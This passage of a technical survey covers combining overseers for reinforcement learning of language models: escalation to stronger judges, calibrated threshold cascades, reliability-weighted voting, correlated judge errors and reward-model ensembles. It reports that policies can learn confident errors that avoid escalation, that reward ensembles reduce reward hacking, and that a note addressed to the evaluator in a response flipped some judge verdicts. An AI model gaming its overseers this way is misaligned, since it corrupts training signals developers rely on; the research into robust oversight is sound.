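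A developer can fit a simple version from audit data, using task type, answer format and the overseers' scores to predict $e_1(x) - e_2(x)$. The audit then needs both the stronger judge's verdict and the trusted verdict on each sampled rollout. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choose which information the expert receives, with a penalty for each item. In training, such a rule could decide whether a reference answer would improve a judge's verdict enough to justify generating it.

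### What can trigger a call

Since $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unknown for any one rollout, a trigger has to rely on something the program can observe. The natural baseline is random choice. As the share of randomly escalated cases rises from 0% to 100%, expected accuracy moves in a straight line from the cheap overseer's to the stronger judge's. Bouchard calculated how far a confidence score improves on that line, averaged over all escalation rates:

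$$\text{average gain} = a_1(1-a_1)\left(R_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(R_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $a_1$ is the weaker overseer's accuracy, and $R_1$ is its score's AUROC, the probability that a random case it got right scores higher than a random case it got wrong. $a_2$ and $R_2$ are the same quantities for the stronger judge, still using the weaker overseer's score. Suppose the accuracies are 80% and 90%, and $R_1$ is 0.8. If the score carries no information about the stronger judge's errors, $R_2$ is 0.5 and the average gain is 4.8 points. If it predicts those errors as well as it predicts the weaker overseer's, $R_2$ is 0.8 and the gain falls to 2.1 points. If the score mostly measures how hard a case is, the stronger judge will receive many cases that it also gets wrong.

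Confidence scores are more useful for some judges than for others. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. When JEV chose the better of two responses, swapping their order changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs. Its confidence was 0.9 or more for only 3 of those changes, so escalating verdicts below 0.9 would have caught almost all of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the changes happened at that level of confidence. With a judge like Gemini, asking twice with the order swapped and escalating when the verdicts differ would catch errors that confidence alone misses.

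Selecting cases by disagreement between different overseers takes more computation than selecting them by low confidence, because both overseers must judge a case before the program can compare their verdicts. But it doesn't depend on either overseer detecting its own errors. In pass-or-fail tasks, one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, whereas a low-confidence verdict may well be right.

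Escalation could also depend on how much harm an error would do. If an overseer accepts $m$ of $G$ rollouts, the GRPO formula gives each accepted rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$. In a group of eight, a single accepted rollout gets +2.65, whereas each of seven accepted rollouts gets +0.38. The same false positive is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly when it is the only acceptance. A developer who can make only a few calls to the stronger judge should consider using them on lone acceptances. If the judge overturns one, the group provides no training signal, which is better than a wrong one. The same applies to lone rejections, which get an advantage of −2.65.

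Any trigger is also worth comparing with simpler ways to spend the same money. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested escalation from a small judge to a large one when the small judge's scores varied widely. At a comparable cost, escalation did not reliably beat adding explicit criteria to the prompt and combining several scores.

### Missing data and real ambiguity

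An overseer may be uncertain because its training included too few similar cases. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and a judge with broader training may be able to resolve it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, as when two essays are equally good and people's preferences split. A stronger judge can still return a verdict in these cases, but there may be no right answer.

Low confidence can mean that a case is debatable or that a better judge could settle it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) collected three to five human opinions on each of 600 pairs of chatbot responses. On pairs where the paper's chain of judges declined to give a verdict, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the other pairs. The judges were therefore declining cases that people also found debatable. Still, most people agreed even on the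 declined pairs, so a better judge could have settled many of them.

Escalation seems useless for some tasks. Li and colleagues tested judges on 200 general responses that people had labeled for whether they contained invented claims. Without a reference, JEV agreed with 53.5% of the labels and the much more expensive GPT-5.4 with 56.0%. JEV's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. If an audit finds this pattern, the developer has to give the judge better evidence or discard the data instead of paying for more verdicts.

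### Routing unfamiliar pairs during training

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed a trigger that is meant to measure only uncertainty caused by missing data, and used it in reinforcement learning. The weaker overseer is a pairwise reward model, which reads a prompt with two responses and estimates the difference between their rewards. An ordinary reward model trained on preferences can add the same amount to every score for a prompt without changing any preference, so two equally good models can give very different scores. Variation between such models' scores is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. The difference between two scores avoids this problem because the added amount cancels out.

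The network turns each pair into a vector $h$. A fixed random transformation converts that vector into 4,096 features, written $\phi(h)$, and the model calculates

$$g = \phi(h)^\top \beta, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

The learned weights $\beta$ give a raw preference $g$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions in feature space the training pairs left uncovered:

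$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i \sigma(p_i)\big(1-\sigma(p_i)\big)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a preference into a probability, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Each training pair makes $\Sigma$ smaller in the direction of its features, so the uncertainty $u$ is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and larger for unfamiliar pairs. Dividing by $u$ shrinks the preference on unfamiliar pairs. If two familiar responses are nearly tied, $g$ is near zero but $u$ is low, so the pair doesn't trigger a call.

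If $u$ is above a threshold $\bar{u}$, the program asks a stronger judge:

$$\tilde{p}(y_i, y_j) = \begin{cases} p(y_i, y_j) & \text{if } u \le \bar{u} \\ J(y_i, y_j) & \text{if } u > \bar{u} \end{cases}$$

In the training runs, $J$ is 2 if the judge prefers $y_i$, −2 if it prefers $y_j$, and 0 for a tie. The advantage of each response is its average difference from the other $K-1$ responses to the prompt:

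$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde{p}(y_i, y_j)$$

Of the four rollouts from earlier, A and D are correct. Suppose the reward model prefers A to B by 0.8, A to C by 1.4 and A to D by 0.9. It also prefers B to C by 0.6 and D to C by 0.2, and it wrongly prefers B to D by 0.3. Only the comparison between B and D is unfamiliar enough to escalate, and the stronger judge prefers D.

| Rollout | Truth | Advantage without the call | Advantage after the call |
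|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | +1.03 | +1.03 |
| B | wrong | +0.03 | −0.73 |
| C | wrong | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| D | correct | −0.33 | +0.43 |

One call corrects the sign for both B and D without changing A or C. The fixed value of 2 also gives the judge's verdict much more weight than the reward model's preference of 0.3, so a mistake by the judge would do more harm.

### What routing gained

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human preferences and used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the stronger judge. They compared their trigger with random routing, which sends the same number of pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of response pairs. RM-Bench is harder because its wrong responses are often better presented than the correct ones.

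| Benchmark | Pairs escalated | Routing by uncertainty | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
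| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Comparing methods by number of judge calls slightly overstates the benefit of routing by uncertainty, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. At 44% escalation on RM-Bench, routing by uncertainty took 3,007 seconds and random routing took 2,615. Interpolated to equal time, the advantage over random routing falls from 4.8 points to about 3.4, which is still substantial.

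The mixture of reward model and judge sometimes scored higher than the judge alone. On RewardBench's chat questions, the reward model scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%, but the mixture reached 98.3% with 42.5% of all pairs escalated. On RM-Bench's safety questions, the mixture scored 92.7% and the judge 92.0%. A mixture can outperform both models when each is right on the cases it handles. On RewardBench's safety questions, however, random routing scored 91.6% and routing by uncertainty 90.0%, probably because many of the reward model's mistakes there were on pairs for which its uncertainty was low.

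The gains in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained the Llama model on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, then measured how often another model preferred its answers to those of an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. The win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending 18% of the pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8% when the pairs were selected by uncertainty and 28.5% when they were selected at random. The 95% intervals are about two points either way, so they overlap. With about 6% of pairs escalated at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no escalation, which also suggests that differences of this size could be noise.

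On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general instruction following, the win rate adjusted for response length rose from 25.4% to 26.5% with routing by uncertainty and to 26.0% with random routing. Xu and colleagues report no training run in which the judge scored every pair, so we can't tell how much improvement was possible. They also didn't compare $u$ with a simpler trigger, such as escalating whenever the reward model's preference is close to zero. The experiments support routing by uncertainty over random routing on benchmarks, but they don't show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped.

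The judge's capacity can determine the escalation threshold before cost does. The judge's host accepted at most 200 requests a minute, and at the highest escalation rate each batch produced about 276. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during the run to keep requests within the limit. But if the threshold rises whenever the queue is full, the policy gets the least scrutiny when its outputs are most unfamiliar.

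### Thresholds with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues let users specify how often the judges must agree with people, then choose confidence thresholds to meet that requirement. A cheap judge evaluates each pair of responses and gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict.

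To set $\lambda$, the user collects a calibration set with human preferences. The program starts with a very strict threshold and counts the judge's disagreements with people among the cases it would decide. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. The program keeps lowering the threshold until the bound would exceed the permitted rate $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the resulting threshold satisfies

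$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, and a threshold would let a single judge decide 200 calibration cases. The judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them. This limit is 7% rather than 10% because the bound allows for luck in the sample. Even with no disagreements, the judge must decide at least 22 cases before the bound falls below 10%.

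In a cascade, the program calibrates each judge on the cases that earlier judges escalated, and divides $\delta$ by the number of judges. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can exceed $\alpha$ only if at least one judge's rate does. The judges' separate chances of exceeding $\alpha$ add up to at most $\delta$, so the chance that any of them does is also at most $\delta$.

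Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, it met the target 90.8% of the time. When they instead chose GPT-4's threshold from its measured error rate, without allowing for sampling error, it met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The cascade gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the cases, so a developer using it in training would need a rule for the other 44%.

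The guarantee holds for any confidence score that tends to fall as errors become more likely, but a better score lets the judges decide more cases. Jung and colleagues show the judge several sets of example preferences, as if from different people, and average the resulting probabilities. On one benchmark, this lowered GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Randomly labeling the examples still lowered it to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than imitating individual people.

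For training, the main weakness is assuming that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Each update changes the policy, and the prompts may change too. In the running example, the share of the judge's acceptances that are wrong rises from 9.7% to 49% when the prompts change from ones the policy solves 50% of the time to ones it solves 10% of the time. As in the audit, calibration cases should also come from different prompts.

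Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although at a target of 85% it gave verdicts on 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%. This is encouraging for moderate changes in the policy, but none of those chatbots had trained against the judges. A policy in training can learn to produce confident errors that never trigger escalation.

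Later methods address parts of the problem. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation. This gives verdicts on more cases than abstaining would, and the combined procedure keeps a guarantee. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of data, monitors incoming cases for drift, and switches to a stricter threshold when it detects a change or an unknown type. A training pipeline would also need fresh labels on the current policy's outputs, because a drift alarm doesn't measure the new error rate.

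### Cascades from 2026

Recent judges that return only probabilities have made the first stage of a cascade very cheap. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18. They set a confidence threshold of 0.9 in advance and sent cases to GPT-6 when JEV's confidence fell below it. On 1,610 new pairs, the cascade scored 93.4% at 41% of GPT-6's cost, while GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%.

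The average combines very different results on the two benchmarks. On RewardBench, the cascade escalated 25% of pairs and beat GPT-6 by 1.3 points. On JudgeBench, where many questions require mathematics, code or logic, it escalated 65% and scored 0.7 points below GPT-6. With GPT-5.6 as the fallback instead, the threshold chosen using the same 96 pairs was 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of those pairs came from JudgeBench.

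Li and colleagues therefore recommend about 100 labelled cases per type of task and a more cautious rule. For each case, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ cases, mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s_d$, a threshold is acceptable if

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

This rule requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. On one new set of tasks, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on the labelled cases, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3 points, so the rule set the threshold at 0.95. Across two new sets, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% but had to escalate 74% of pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

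Escalation improved accuracy less when judges applied rubrics. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined JEV's most confident errors on seven sets of graded criteria. Three language-model judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade from JEV to one of these judges beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. With realistic thresholds, cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of nine datasets, although on seven they could match the best language-model judge for less than half its cost.

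On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Reasoning probably helps more when a judge must work out an answer than when it must predict how people would apply a scale. The rubric labels are also less certain, since human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors with several ratings. A developer should therefore measure how often the stronger judge corrects the cheaper one on each type of task before paying for escalation.

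A strong first stage reduces the number of calls to the stronger judge. The cascade in Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) matched Claude Opus 5.5 on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, while escalating only 17% of cases. On JudgeBench, it was still two points behind after escalating 60%. The first stage also needs to resist manipulation, because the policy writes the text that the judge reads. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong response, JEV reversed 23% of its correct verdicts, while DReX-Max, another cheap judge, reversed none.

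Subramanian also tested using the stronger model once per prompt instead of once per disputed rollout. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer, and JEV compared 16 responses with it. JEV's top choice was correct on 90.8% of prompts. Having GPT-5.6 score every response with reasoning raised this to 91.2% but cost about 16 times as much. The reference method suits GRPO's groups of rollouts, but a wrong reference would corrupt the scores for the whole group. References also lowered JEV's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4% on RewardBench 2, where the judge chooses among four responses.

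Using more than two stages is rarely worthwhile. Bouchard compared cascades of up to five models with the best two-model cascades at the same budget, though the models answered questions rather than judged responses. Extra stages did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of five benchmarks when confidence scores were very accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. The benefit didn't persist when the scores also reflected difficulty that all the models shared.

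## Weighing several overseers by their reliability

A developer can treat every overseer's verdict as evidence and calculate how likely the rollout is to be correct. More reliable overseers get more weight, but no single overseer always decides the result. Under a precedence rule or an escalation, by contrast, one overseer's verdict settles the dispute and the others are ignored.

### Turning votes into odds

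Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 10% of wrong ones. An acceptance from it makes the odds that a rollout is correct nine times higher, and a rejection makes them nine times lower. If the overseers' errors are independent, the program can multiply these factors together, or equivalently add their logarithms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{votes})} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{\text{TPR}_i}{\text{FPR}_i} & \text{if } i \text{ accepts} \\[8pt] \log\dfrac{1-\text{TPR}_i}{1-\text{FPR}_i} & \text{if } i \text{ rejects} \end{cases}$$

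Here $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that are correct, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the same rule for any number of possible labels. If an overseer has the same accuracy $a$ on correct and wrong rollouts, its weight is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, the log-odds of being right.

Suppose three overseers have accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%, and half of the rollouts are correct. The weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85. If the two weak overseers accept a rollout and the reliable one rejects it, the total is 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.94 = −1.25, so the rollout has only a 22% chance of being correct. A majority vote would accept it. The two weak overseers would outweigh the reliable one only if its accuracy were below about 84%.

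The overseers in the running example have different weights for acceptances and rejections:

| Overseer | Weight if it accepts | Weight if it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | +5.37 | −1.96 |
| Judge | +2.23 | −2.20 |
| Stronger judge | +3.46 | −2.97 |

The checker almost never accepts a wrong rollout, so a rollout that it accepts and both judges reject is still slightly more likely to be correct than not (55%). But the checker's rejection is weaker evidence than either judge's, because it rejects many correct rollouts. A single reliability score for each overseer would hide this difference.

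With only the checker and the first judge, the weighted vote reduces to one of the precedence rules. When half of the rollouts are correct, the rule is "either accepts". On prompts that the policy solves 10% of the time, a rollout that only the judge accepts has a 13% chance of being correct, so the rule becomes "checker wins". The formula switches rules automatically if the program has a reasonable estimate of $\pi$ for each prompt.

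### Learning the weights without true labels

An audit with trusted labels measures the overseers' error rates directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without such labels. They considered medical records, where several observers may record a patient's answer differently and nobody knows the true answer.

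In their model, each item has a hidden true label, and each observer has a table of the probabilities of giving each label for each possible true label. The table is the same for every item. The model also assumes that observers' errors are independent of one another given the true label.

If the program had the true labels, it could count each overseer's errors. If it had the error rates, it could infer the labels with the formula above. It has neither, so it guesses one and alternates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, set out the two steps. For pass-or-fail verdicts, let $q_j$ be the current probability that rollout $j$ is correct, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if overseer $i$ accepts it and 0 otherwise. The program first estimates the error rates:

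$$\text{TPR}_i = \frac{\sum_j q_j v_{ij}}{\sum_j q_j}, \qquad \text{FPR}_i = \frac{\sum_j (1-q_j)\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j (1-q_j)}$$

Then it uses these rates to recalculate every $q_j$, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose all three overseers in the running example grade all 10,000 rollouts, and the program starts from a majority vote. The majority accepts 4,894 rollouts. Treating those as correct gives the checker an estimated true-positive rate of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. After one more round, the estimates are 86.7% and 0.7%, and further rounds bring them towards the true values of 86% and 0.4%.

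This works because the example satisfies the model's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues warn that even then the loop can settle on different answers from different starting points, and they propose a better starting estimate. The votes also don't determine which label is which, since swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout fits them equally well, so the developer has to assume that the overseers are mostly better than chance.

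Two overseers produce four combinations of verdicts, which is too little information to estimate four error rates and the share of correct rollouts. Three overseers produce just enough information. But with three, the statistical model can usually match the observed counts exactly even if the overseers tend to make the same errors, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the estimates are right.

When the assumptions hold, weighting can be far better than counting votes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which most labelers are spammers. Adding labelers never makes majority voting reliable in this example, but it reduces the errors of Dawid and Skene's method exponentially fast.

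*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to labeling functions, short programs that each express a rule of thumb. A function can abstain, so the model estimates both how often each function gives a label and how often that label is right. This suits checkers that sometimes crash, because a missing verdict adds nothing to the total instead of counting as a rejection. Users can also declare that two functions are similar, or that one tends to fix the other's mistakes, which is roughly what an appeal model does.

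The method outputs a probability for each item, and the user trains a final model on these probabilities. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a complete system. Learning the weights improved the final model's performance by 5.81% over combining the labels without weights. A developer could train a reward model on combined verdicts in the same way.

With three overseers, simple algebra can replace the loop. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, write each verdict as +1 or −1. Let $a_i$ be twice overseer $i$'s accuracy minus one, and let $E_{ij}$ be the rate at which overseers $i$ and $j$ agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their errors are independent, $E_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and the three pairs give three equations. Solving them gives

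$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

and similar expressions for the other two. In the earlier example, the 95% overseer agrees with each 70% overseer on 68% of rollouts, and the weak overseers agree with each other on 58%. The $E$ values are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, so $a_1$ is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 95%, as it should be.

Suppose the weak overseers share some errors and agree on 80% of rollouts, although each is still right 70% of the time. The same formula then estimates the reliable overseer's accuracy at 73% and each weak overseer's at 89%. A weighted vote would follow the two weak overseers whenever they agreed. Any method that learns reliability from agreement can overestimate the reliability of overseers that share errors.

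### How many votes a panel contains

If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a common measure of how much independent information their votes carry is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This is the formula used earlier for errors within a group of rollouts, applied to different judges grading the same item. Nine judges count as nine if the correlation is 0 and as one if it is 1.

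In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The test used 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, and Kohli treated the most common human label as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

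The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Ambiguity in some of these items makes judges err together, but it doesn't explain the whole effect, because panels of ten human labels drawn from the same data amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The models also amounted to only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench. Asking them to reason before answering raised the correlation on the sentence task to 0.456.

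Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family averaged a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

Newer judges are more accurate but share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench:

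| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six large models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Six large and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, so a developer shouldn't choose judges by their number of effective votes. That number indicates how much to trust the judges' agreement, not how often they are right. The small models did add some independent information to the six large ones, because the errors of a large and a small model had an average correlation of only 0.07.

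Correlation between overseers' votes can be measured without trusted labels, but it can be a misleading measure of shared errors. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges that strongly preferred one position already supported the worse response. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The judges looked more independent even though their majority had become less reliable. The developer therefore needs some trusted labels to measure how often overseers make the same mistakes.

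### What shared errors do to the running example

The stronger judge, which settles all 1,560 disagreements, was assumed to accept only 3% of the wrong rollouts it saw. If it instead repeats 60% of the first judge's false acceptances, it accepts about 289 of the 482 wrong rollouts that only the first judge accepts. The total that get through is then about 292, including the 2 that both original overseers accept and perhaps one that only the checker accepts.

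The false-positive rate after escalation is therefore about 6% instead of 0.3%. J falls from 0.972 to about 0.92. This is still higher than the checker's 0.856, but the rule accepts almost 15 times as many wrong rollouts as the checker alone.

An overlap this large also means that the stronger judge's overall false-positive rate is at least 5.8%, since it accepts 60% of the first judge's 484 false positives. If the rate were 3%, the judge would accept only 150 wrong rollouts, and the rate after escalation could not exceed about 3%, which is still around nine times the figure for independent errors. The stronger judge's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict how it will decide disputed cases.

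Weighted voting with the old error rates would not reveal the problem. If both judges accept a rollout and the checker rejects it, the weights give a 98% chance that the rollout is correct. The true figure is now 67%, because this combination of verdicts now covers about 599 correct rollouts and 289 wrong ones.

A developer with only three overseers can avoid assuming that their errors are independent. Three pass-or-fail verdicts have eight possible combinations, so an auditor could check 200 rollouts from each and directly estimate how often rollouts with that combination should pass. This takes up to 1,600 checks, but the estimates account for any errors the overseers share. Nine overseers would have 512 combinations, which would be hard to handle without a statistical model.

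### Correcting for shared errors

More elaborate voting rules recovered little of the accuracy Kohli's panel had lost to shared errors. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly worse than a majority vote. Across four datasets, neither it nor a vote weighted by measured accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset.

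Hossain and colleagues had similar trouble with rules for choosing which examples to keep. A rule that discounted agreement between correlated judges never clearly beat keeping the examples with the largest majorities, and it was 3.3 points less precise in the test with 20% of labels reversed. They also trained a program to choose a rule using 100 labeled examples, and it chose the plain majority on each of eight factuality datasets.

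Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report better results. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences, such as length or style, that sway several judges at once. The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix and splits it into two parts:

$$\Theta = S - L$$

The sparse matrix $S$ records direct links between particular judges, and the low-rank matrix $L$ captures the few hidden factors that affect many judges. CARE-SVD treats the strongest pattern in $L$ as quality and weights the judges accordingly. CARE-Tensor uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are known. It then estimates those factors from the three groups' joint scores, much as Fu and colleagues use three overseers.

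Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 judges with up to 14 billion parameters each. The table shows accuracy on six preference and classification datasets.

| Dataset | Majority | Average score | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
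| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote and the average on all six. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three, so a developer would want a labeled sample before choosing between them. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, compares CARE-SVD with a majority vote on UltraFeedback, in a different set of tests where judges gave numerical ratings. The reduction was about 9% against the plain average of the ratings, which is the more natural baseline there.

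Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other voting rules, but did not test CARE. Both sets of results may be right. Kohli's judges were large models that returned a single label, while CARE used numerical scores from many small models. Scores carry more information and leave more room for correction. CARE also assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length influenced all their scores more than quality did, CARE-SVD would treat length as quality. The evidence supports trying CARE with a large panel of small scoring judges, but nobody has shown that it helps with two or three strong judges that share most of their errors.

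### Combining reward-model scores

A developer can combine the scores of several reward models without converting them to votes. The three usual ways are to take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. With $k$ models and a constant $\alpha$, the penalized reward is

$$r = \bar{r} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar{r})^2$$

Suppose three reward models score a wrong rollout, B, and a correct one, D, and $\alpha$ is 0.5:

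| Rollout | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong) | 4, 3, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| D (correct) | 2.2, 2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean favors B because two models overrate it, while the minimum and the penalty favor D. The minimum and the penalty make it harder for a policy to exploit a flaw in one model, but none of the formulas would help if all three models had overrated B.

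Most of the research behind these formulas dates from 2023 to 2025 and is better read as history than as a guide to current reward models. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) credit Coste and colleagues with introducing the minimum to language models in 2023. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found the same year that ensembles reduced reward hacking in some settings. Yan and colleagues argue that using the minimum alone makes training too cautious, and propose a weighted average of an ordinary reward and the worst-case reward.

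In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a single reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82.9% on RewardBench. Five such models combined scored 84.8% with the mean, 84.0% with the variance penalty and 82.4% with the minimum. Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure how well the models resist a policy that exploits their flaws, so the minimum could still be useful in training. More seriously, the five models disagreed about as much on familiar chat data as on unfamiliar mathematics, law and foreign-language text, so their disagreement was a poor sign that an input was unfamiliar.

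### Removing contradictory preferences

A judge that compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can match all three preferences in this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that matching rewards exist exactly when the preferences contain no such cycle.

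Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found preference cycles in 5.0% of GPT-5.2's evaluations of four responses and 8.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Their method for removing these cycles is called Topological Consensus Rewards (Deconflicted Graph Rewards in an earlier version). The judge compares every pair of rollouts for a prompt. The program then searches for a ranking that contradicts as few of these preferences as possible, and discards the preferences that contradict it. Each rollout's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO converts into advantages as usual.

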